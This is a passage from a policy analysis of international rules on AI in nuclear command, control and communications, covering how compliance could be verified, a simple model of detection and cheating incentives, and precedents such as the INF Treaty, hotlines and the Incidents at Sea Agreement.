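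The Federation of American Scientists lists eight places where AI can enter nuclear systems. The rule's revised clauses cover monitoring, planning, advice to leaders and the direction of forces. They leave out research, maintenance and routine force management, which seems right because mistakes there are less urgent. They also leave out communications, which is a gap because software that reroutes military messages during an attack could delay an order to stop firing, and none of the three clauses would require a person to notice the delay.

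## How could compliance be checked?

For each clause of the sample rule, a rival would have to believe a claim about the inside of a command post, such as that software has no route to the launch controls. States usually settle such doubts through verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply. Inspectors have verified limits on missiles for decades because they can count and measure them, but software would be much harder to check.

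### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s in sealed canisters at former SS-20 bases, and American negotiators feared that some of the canisters might hide SS-20s.

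The solution relied on the fast neutrons that warheads give off, which inspectors can detect from outside a canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured the neutrons from both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings.
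2. At later inspections, the team measured canisters from the outside and compared the results with these benchmarks.
3. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Up to 30 American inspectors also kept watch outside the factory in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25 and had once assembled the SS-20. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could weigh, measure and scan the railcars that left it. The second stage of an SS-25 was 20 cm longer than an SS-20's. Eight times a year, they could look inside a canister of their choice. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, eight random checks would have had a 57% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^8).

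This method suited the problem unusually well. Both governments agreed on a physical difference between legal and banned missiles, and Soviet crews could not quickly convert one into the other. The readings also revealed little of military value, since knowing that an SS-25 had one warhead did not help anyone destroy it.

### Why software is harder to inspect

A rule might let a state use AI to schedule missile maintenance but not to rank nuclear targets. The two programs could run on identical computers, and a technician could swap them as soon as the inspectors left. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with uranium, where inspectors can measure enrichment to tell reactor fuel from weapons material. Computers carry no such physical trace of what they have calculated. Frequent visits would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that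 inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, and it is one reason governments' pledges on human control are so vague. An enemy who saw the code of a warning system would learn which signals the system ignores and which ones trigger an alarm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar problem in the history of nuclear safety. Countries could share complex safety technology only if they trusted each other a great deal, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

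The inspectors' own equipment can also cause suspicion. Kowitt and colleagues explain that a digital device for checking warheads may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can rule out a hidden function that leaks or falsifies data. They built a neutron counter from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to examine individually. In a test, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Nobody could build a computer from such parts that could analyse a modern AI model, so software inspectors would have to use machines that both sides would find hard to trust.

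Inspectors would also need to know what counts as a violation. The INF Treaty gave its inspectors a number of warheads and a length in metres to check, but Kimball points out that there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for human control of nuclear weapons.

### What each method can show

The available methods differ in what they can prove and in how much they would reveal about NC3:

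| Method | What it can establish | Could it apply to NC3? | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state claims about its systems | Yes | Little, if they stay general |
| Observed exercises | That a crew can follow the agreed procedure | Partly | Timings and routines |
| Procedures and staffing | Who must approve an action, and whether they have time to check it | Yes | Which people and posts an enemy should attack |
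| Test records | How often a system failed in known conditions | In summary | Weaknesses, if the records are detailed |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular chip ran a particular program | Perhaps, with new hardware | Little, unless the hardware has a back door |
| Chip monitoring | Where large groups of AI chips are and roughly what they do | Hardly | The location and workload of data centres |
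| Whistleblowers and interviews | That a hidden violation exists | Yes, at great risk to the whistleblower | Anything the person knows |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Yes, without the other state's consent | Weaknesses the spying state could exploit |

A state can make its declaration harder to change later by using a cryptographic commitment. It could list every NC3 system and what AI does in it, convert each line, together with a secret random number, into a short code, and give its rival all the codes. The rival cannot work back from the codes to the list. If the two governments later agree to check a line, the state reveals that line and its random number, and the rival confirms that they produce the same code. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed such commitments in 1990 for declaring NATO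 and Soviet forces in Europe. A commitment shows that a state has not changed its declaration, but not that the declaration was true or complete.

Staffing records can expose a false declaration without revealing any code. If a state declares that officers spend two minutes on each of 300 alerts in a shift, the work takes ten hours in total, so a roster with one officer on an eight-hour shift would contradict the declaration. An observed exercise adds evidence that the crew knows the procedure, though the crew may behave differently when foreigners are watching and nobody expects a real attack.

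Test records already exist in some form. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) reports that an American instruction from 2020 treats NC3 as a testable system and quantifies the reliability of its command procedures. Disclosing the full results would show an enemy when orders were most likely to fail. A safer summary might give only the number of false alarms that testers planted and the number that operators rejected.

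Inspectors could in principle go further and use cryptography to prove which program a computer ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features in AI chips that could record traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis. An inspector could then compare the record with the program the state had declared. But the inspector would have to trust the chip's maker, and Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem. The proof would also cover only chips with these features, so it could not rule out the use of undeclared computers.

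Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security chip and have the device lock itself if the two chips' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. Examining one in every 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices (1 − 0.999^1000). Aarne and Petrie also discuss using such chips to prove that a drone keeps a human in the loop, but they call this speculative, partly because a state at war might replace the chip with an unrestricted one.

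### Watching chips and listening to people

Recent research on verifying AI has mostly focused on large data centres. Baker and colleagues consider devices that would intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure properties such as power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how response times can be used to narrow down a chip's location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of it.

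These tools would suit an agreement to limit the race for superintelligence much better than a rule on NC3. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates, from a single analysis, that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. But a program that classifies heat signals might need only a few chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that monitoring reveals fewer secrets. That would make inspections easier to accept, but they would not cover command posts.

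Human sources can already be used to check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that whistleblowers, interviews and traditional intelligence would be straightforward to use, while checking what chips are doing still needs substantial research. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret NC3 project could be much smaller, and fewer people will need to know about it as AI does more of the programming. Its staff would also be carefully vetted officers who risked prison or worse for talking to foreigners.

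Intelligence agencies could check for banned software without a rival's permission, but breaking into its command network to do so could look like preparation for a first strike.

### An inspection example

Suppose two states agree not to connect the computers that process warnings to the machines that send launch orders. Inspectors visit four of each state's ten command posts every year, chosen at random. One state secretly installs a connection at one post. The inspectors have a 40% chance of visiting that post and an assumed 60% chance of finding the connection if they do. The chance of detection in a year is therefore 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%.

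Whether this is enough depends on the stakes. Let *g* be the state's gain if nobody notices the cheating, *c* its cost if someone does, and *d* the chance of detection. If complying brings 0, cheating brings on average:

(1 − *d*) × *g* − *d* × *c*

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means that *d* must be at least *g* ÷ (*g* + *c*).

| Case | Gain *g* | Cost *c* | Detection needed | Is 24% enough? |
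|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, heavy cost | 2 | 8 | 20% | Yes |
| Large gain, light cost | 8 | 2 | 80% | No |

In the first case, a shortcut might save a few seconds, and the state values the agreement. In the second, the government might believe that it could not retaliate without the connection, while its rival has few ways left to punish it.

The 24% figure also depends on the state being unable to hide the violation before the inspectors arrive. Under the INF Treaty, the host country had up to nine hours to take a team to the site it wanted to inspect. That was too little time to convert a base full of missiles, but a technician could unplug a cable and reinstall the old software. If this reduced the chance of finding the connection from 60% to 10%, the overall chance of detection would fall to 4%, too low even in the first case. An independent 20% chance that an insider reports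 the violation would raise it to 23% (1 − 0.96 × 0.80), so almost all of the deterrent would come from people who work at the post.

False accusations weaken the incentive to comply. Inspectors might find a cable that one side calls a maintenance link and the other calls a violation. If an honest state had a 10% chance of being punished anyway, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise to (*g* + 0.1 × *c*) ÷ (*g* + *c*). In the first case, that is 28%, so a 24% chance of catching a cheat would no longer be enough.

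A state that wants to cheat will look for the route where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues point out that the overall chance of catching it is therefore roughly the chance on that route. If inspectors would find 90% of violations at declared command posts but only 5% at undeclared ones, the state would build an undeclared post and face about a 5% chance of being caught.

The consequences of getting caught depend on how other governments respond, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not analyze. The response can be weak, as it was under the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The withdrawal freed both countries to build such missiles, so it may not have punished Russia much.

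### Are unverifiable limits worthless?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argues against relying on agreements to limit military AI, which he calls "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could observe an opponent building silos and submarines during the Cold War, but they cannot observe software being developed indoors, and inspectors would struggle to identify a disguised program. A state that complied with such an agreement might give up a useful tool while its rival secretly kept one. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Dakin, 2026), a Princeton thesis that draws on 20 expert interviews, also finds that verification problems make agreements on AI in NC3 less feasible.

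Lin is right that nobody can offer high confidence in compliance, but the inspection example shows that a state may need much less. When a state would gain little by cheating and lose a lot if caught, a one-in-five chance of detection can be enough to deter it. Lin's argument is strongest for tools that could decide a war, because a government would want near certainty that its rival did not have them.

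Some limits are worth keeping whatever a rival does. Suppose automatic launch would give a state an advantage worth 2, but the risk of an accidental war would bring an average loss of 3. Its gain from cheating is then −1, so it does better to comply even if nobody could catch it. Lin recommends such self-restraint. He considers AI in nuclear systems less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, companies already use something similar, people have time to review the output, and testers can check it against the facts. It also helps if operators can carry on without the AI and can contain its worst failures. By these tests, maintenance software is much safer than software that judges an enemy's intentions.

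The same reasoning applies to fail-safe reviews and similar safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) urged the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to support them in a joint statement.

States would not keep every limit out of self-interest alone. A navy that stopped tracking enemy submarines would lose an advantage without making itself much safer from accidents, so it would want proof that its rival had stopped too. A government may also underestimate the risk of an accident, or decide in a crisis that speed matters more.

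The history of biological weapons supports both sides of this dispute. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because such weapons seemed to have little military use. No treaty yet required him to do so, which shows that a state can restrain itself without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned the weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which shows why states should not assume that their rivals are restraining themselves. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989. The convention still has no formal verification, which Fujimoto and Benz blame on the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills and the many peaceful uses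 of biology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

### Which rules outsiders could check

The rules proposed so far vary widely in how far outsiders could check them:

| Rule | What outsiders could use | How far they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No threats of automatic launch | Public and diplomatic statements | Almost fully |
| Notice of exercises and working hotlines | Whether messages arrive and somebody answers | Almost fully |
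| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Radiation readings and visits to storage sites | Well, where inspectors have access |
| Limits on training the largest AI models | Chip monitoring, staff and intelligence | Partly, and better with new equipment |
| No link between warning and launch systems | Site visits and insiders | Partly |
| Human approval of every launch | Procedures, rosters and exercises | Weakly |
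| No cyberattacks on NC3 that AI starts by itself | Traces of an intrusion | Weakly, since the traces may not show whether a person ordered it |
| No high-risk models in NC3 | Insiders and intelligence | Hardly |
| A maximum yearly chance of accidental launch | The state's own calculations | Hardly |

Hotlines and notices are easy to check because the other government takes part in them. The European Leadership Network's Nikita Gryazin wants states to test hotlines regularly.

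A ban on nuclear-armed drones comes closest to the INF example. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes neutron detectors that American inspectors used in Russia to confirm that objects were not nuclear. A drone without a warhead could be given one later, so inspectors would also have to check nearby stores. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, rehearsed much of this in a field test, the *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023). The test assumed an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at bases with nuclear-capable missiles or aircraft, and the team tried ways to confirm that the items there were non-nuclear. Inspectors could not check an underwater drone on patrol until it returned to port.

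Human control is much harder to verify, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of checking it in each other's nuclear forces. Because inspectors cannot measure "meaningful" control, drafters could tie the rule to something inspectors could see, such as whether two officers have to enter a launch order by hand on machines with no data connection. Like other firebreaks, this requirement would not stop the officers from acting on a false report.

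## Would such rules make nuclear war less likely?

A rule on military AI makes nuclear war less likely only if it influences the decisions that lead to nuclear use. It could do so by changing what a state does, what its rival believes, how much time leaders have, or how they interpret an accident. A state could obey a rule without lowering the risk, for instance if the rule forbade something the state never meant to do.

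In Ellsberg's model, protecting a state's ability to retaliate raises the threshold for striking first. Reassurance lowers a leader's estimate of how likely the enemy is to attack, extra time lets the leader correct that estimate, and a good explanation of an accident keeps the estimate from jumping.

Arms race stability depends on similar beliefs, held over years rather than minutes. A government that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to build more, while one that suspects a rival of running a secret programme will prepare for the worst. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans feared Soviet leads that did not exist. A supposed lead in software would be even harder to disprove.

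### Three rules and their effects

A rule that only people may authorise nuclear use would change little of what governments do, since most seem not to want automatic launch. Its main benefit would be reassurance, because a government that stopped suspecting its rival of having an automatic system would have less reason to sabotage that system or build its own. But the rule would not give leaders more time or help them recognise a false alarm. Horowitz also expects states that doubt their second-strike forces to be less willing to sign, because automatic triggers appeal most to governments that fear losing their leaders. The states most willing to sign would therefore be those with little interest in automatic triggers anyway.

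A ban on attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could do more to make nuclear war less likely. Leaders who expected to be able to give orders after an attack could wait before launching, and would have less need for extra warheads as insurance. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine have already raised fears for the security of nuclear command.

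However, such a ban would also make any attack more alarming. Suppose a leader in a conventional war puts the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 10%, and then loses an early-warning radar. An enemy about to launch nuclear weapons would destroy that radar 90% of the time. Without a ban, an enemy with no nuclear plans would destroy it 50% of the time, because it also helps direct air defences. Under a ban that mostly works, such an enemy would destroy it only 5% of the time, usually by mistake. Losing the radar should therefore raise the leader's estimate to about 17% without a ban, but to about 67% with one.

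Suppose the two sides also have a hotline. A state that hit the radar by mistake would explain the error at once 90% of the time, and a state planning a nuclear attack would falsely claim a mistake half the time.

| What the leader knows | Chance that a nuclear attack is coming |
|---|---|
| The radar is gone, and there is no ban | 17% |
| The radar is gone despite a ban | 67% |
| The radar is gone despite a ban, and the enemy calls it a mistake | 53% |
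| The radar is gone despite a ban, and the enemy says nothing | 91% |

With the 60% threshold from Ellsberg's starting case, a leader who lost the radar would strike first under the ban, unless the enemy explained the loss, but would wait if there were no ban. The ban is still worth having, because without it the leader would lose the radar in half of all such wars and have to judge later warnings without that radar. But the ban needs a reliable way to explain accidents. Silence on a working hotline is worse than having no hotline, which is a serious problem if one side's officers cannot reply without permission.

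Rules on conventional autonomous weapons would mainly give leaders more time. If a person had to approve each attack by an uncrewed boat, a clash would unfold more slowly in its first minutes, and leaders could more easily stop it before it reached forces with nuclear roles. These rules would do less to slow an arms race, because each navy would keep its boats. AI Frontiers contrasts today's fear of a decisive lead in AI with the naval race before the First World War. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships, 59% of Britain's 29, yet its fleet remained a threat during the war. Few governments today would feel safe with 59% of a rival's AI capability, even if both had agreed to rules on drones.

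### How rules could backfire

False reassurance is a danger mainly with promises to keep humans in control. Suppose the yearly chance of a mistaken nuclear launch is 10 in 10,000, with 1 coming from automatic systems and 9 from people acting on bad information. A perfect ban on automatic launch would lower the total to 9 in 10,000. If ministers then felt safe enough to adopt unreliable advisory software that raised the remaining risk by 20%, the total would be 10.8 in 10,000, higher than before the ban.

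A state would gain an advantage by cheating only if the violation is useful when kept secret. An automatic launch system deters nobody if it is hidden, so a state that secretly built one would gain little beyond confidence that it could retaliate. Hidden access to a rival's command network, however, is valuable because it is secret, and a rival that trusted the ban might guard its network less carefully. States can limit this harm by defending their networks as if no ban existed.

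A rule could also keep software that reduces false alarms out of warning systems. Horowitz uses the term "trust gap" for the period when people trust a new technology less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. A treaty written during such a period could preserve the distrust long after the software improves, which is another reason to give any ban a fixed, renewable term. But Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust may be safer than too much in missile warning, because it offsets automation bias.

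Weaker states might replace a forbidden system with a more dangerous one. A government that gave up automatic retaliation would still fear losing its leaders, so it might disperse its weapons and let local commanders fire them. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of launching without a valid order, the combined risk would be about 1 in 500 a year. If the automatic system's risk of misfiring had been 1 in 1,000 a year, the rule would have doubled the risk of an unordered launch. Sturdier communications would reduce the pressure to delegate, so a limit on automation works better alongside a ban on attacking command networks.

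Finally, leaders who feel safer from nuclear war may fight more conventional wars, a problem strategists call the stability–instability paradox. Suppose two rivals have a 2% chance of war each year, and 10% of wars become nuclear, for a yearly nuclear risk of 0.2%. If a rule cut the share of wars that became nuclear to 6%, but the chance of war doubled to 4%, the nuclear risk would rise to 0.24%. The rule would lower nuclear risk only if the yearly chance of war stayed below about 3.3%. Uncrewed weapons could add to the problem because they let leaders start a war while risking fewer of their own people.

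### Talking and keeping a distance

The closest precedents for a channel to report AI incidents are the Cold War's hotline and naval rules. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, opened in August 1963.

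The American and Soviet governments exchanged 20 messages over their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Lyndon Johnson used it to assure Moscow that he also wanted a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, summarised one message as "if you want war, you will get war", and Johnson responded by sending the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used the hotline to put pressure on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan.

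The hotline's record shows that rivals will maintain a channel for decades and use it when they are close to a clash. Nobody knows how many wars it prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Leaders also saved it for dangerous moments, so its use would correlate with crises even if it helped to end them. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have come to value hotlines more for prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. If so, the announcement of an AI hotline is weak evidence that governments will use it in a crisis.

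The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a more measurable record. Before it, American and Soviet ships had collided, and aircraft had flown dangerously close to warships. The agreement told crews to keep clear of each other and forbade simulated attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also required three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, routed incident reports through naval attachés, and set up yearly reviews. Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

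The yearly reviews continued even when relations were bad. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) recounts that in April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet crews of eight incidents around one American ship. Officials considered postponing the review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that it was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after Americans raised them, and that his own pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

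This is good evidence that modest rules can change what crews do, but weaker evidence that they make nuclear war less likely. Relations were already improving in 1972, which probably explains part of the fall in incidents, and the United States still raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during the 1973 war. Horowitz judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

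Horowitz nevertheless proposes a similar agreement under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. He expects it to work best in peacetime, since nobody can see from outside how autonomous a vessel is. Software would make it easier for a navy to change a dangerous manoeuvre as agreed, because it could update every boat at once. But a later update could unintentionally bring the manoeuvre back.

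Agreements to give advance notice of missile launches have also lasted. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, call them "durable and successful" and want more states to join, since more countries and companies now launch rockets. But in January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile because Norway's announcement, made weeks earlier, had not reached them. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if its messages reached a foreign ministry but not the people who needed them.

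### Restraint without inspection

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to most of what Bush had asked. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, calls these steps "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which were politically but not legally binding and included no verification.

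The American half of the initiatives worked quickly. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. Bush also ended the constant alert of American bombers, which directly reduced the danger of a hasty launch. Gorbachev made a matching promise, but it changed little because Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert.

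Russia's compliance is uncertain. Its reports to Washington became less informative and then stopped, and some Russian officials have since denied that the promises still apply. The Arms Control Association quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry's claim that Russia had "practically carried out in full" its reductions. The Atlantic Council notes that Russia kept far more short-range weapons than the United States. The larger stockpile alone does not prove a breach, because Russia had not promised to destroy all of these weapons.

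The former officials Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success, because Washington had been ready to make most of the cuts alone. The initiatives are therefore a good model for restraint that a state wants anyway, such as refusing to automate a launch, but a poor guide to whether a state would give up something it valued. The Soviet Union was also collapsing, and both governments feared losing control of its weapons. Koch doubts that anything similar will happen again.

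In 1979, while the Soviet Union was secretly breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the matter was not settled until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. An accident with secret software might leave even less evidence. But the case does not show that the ban made anyone less safe from nuclear war, and the Soviet Union had biological weapons before it joined. The United States also lost little by complying, because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, whereas a state that gave up a tool its second strike depended on would lose much more.

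The newest precedent concerns satellites, including those that warn of missile attacks. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, a few months after a Russian test scattered more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. That December the UN General Assembly called for similar promises by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those opposed.

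No state openly carried out such a test in the next three years, but this is weak evidence that the moratorium worked. Between 2007 and 2021, four states each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. If such tests happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 45% chance of a three-year gap even without a moratorium. The promise is also easier to check than a rule against secret AI tests, which leave no debris visible from the ground. And it doesn't cover every threat to satellites. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which a state could prepare without breaking the moratorium.

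### Different rivals, different effects

Russia and the United States have large, varied arsenals, so neither is likely to lose its whole second-strike capability to AI. For them the more urgent danger is a false or misunderstood warning, and notices, hotlines and checks on warning software would help most. They also have the longest experience with such measures. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023 reports that their 1972 naval agreement was still in force. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is the main obstacle to a ban on them, and Horowitz thinks Russia's sense that its conventional forces are weak may explain that interest.

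The main concern between the United States and China is whether China's smaller arsenal would survive an attack. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear AI will help American forces find Chinese launchers and destroy them with conventional weapons. China has proposed agreements against using AI-enabled weapons on each other's strategic assets. Such a rule could weaken the case for launch on warning and for building more missiles. But it would limit China too, because Chinese planners have considered striking American satellites that have both nuclear and conventional roles early in a war over Taiwan. Washington could reasonably ask Beijing to name those satellites among the protected assets.

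Pedrozo opposed a naval incidents agreement with China partly because it would not cover the fishing boats and coastguard-type vessels that did most of the harassing. AI rules could have a similar gap, since a state could put autonomous systems on civilian ships. His argument that China's navy did not deserve equal status is much weaker now that it has more ships than the American navy. The Naval Institute article objects instead that US-Chinese understandings already contain the mechanisms that made the Soviet agreement work. If so, using those mechanisms matters more than signing another agreement.

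Missiles could cross the border between India and Pakistan within minutes, so a rule that promised leaders time to decide would be hard to keep. Rules for explaining accidents matter more. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly admitted it two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have if the accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025. The two countries already notify each other of ballistic missile tests and exchange yearly lists of nuclear sites that they have promised not to attack. Extending the test notices to cruise missiles and autonomous drones would be a modest step. Stricter limits would be harder because India also prepares for conflict with China, and Pakistan would respond to whatever India kept for that purpose.

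A rule could most easily backfire with North Korea. Horowitz lists it with Pakistan among the states that might be tempted to automate because they consider their forces vulnerable. He adds that autocrats may like machines that reduce their dependence on soldiers who could disobey. Asking Kim Jong Un to forswear automatic retaliation while South Korea and the United States have plans to strike his missiles and command posts would probably fail, or push him towards delegating launch authority. A private assurance that they would not attack his command system unless he was about to use nuclear weapons might reduce his fear, but he would have little reason to believe it. Steps that don't require North Korea's agreement, such as keeping autonomous drones away from the border, are more realistic.

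### National policy and international norms

A national policy can start an international norm. Eight months before the UN General Assembly called for a halt to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, the United States promised not to conduct them. It could not credibly have asked others to stop while continuing its own. Domestic law can also make a promise more believable to a rival, because one leader cannot easily repeal a law.

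Rules can also influence relations between rivals. In 1980 the duty to hold a yearly naval review gave a Pentagon lawyer an argument for meeting the Soviets when his colleagues wanted to wait. A regular meeting on AI incidents could similarly keep rivals talking when domestic politics favoured cutting off contact. Officials preparing for the meeting would also have to find out what their own forces' systems had done.

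Domestic politics can also limit what governments can agree to internationally. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to seek verifiable limits on short-range nuclear weapons. Koch takes this as a sign that the Senate would have opposed another round of unverified mutual cuts. A similar demand for verifiable limits on AI would rule out most useful promises about software. Governments also weaken a norm when they follow it themselves but vote against it internationally, or when they endorse it while their armed forces reward speed over checking.

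For now, a promise about nuclear AI would require the Pentagon to give up little. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Once a command has bought a system, trained its crews and built war plans around it, its officers will have new reasons to oppose a rule.
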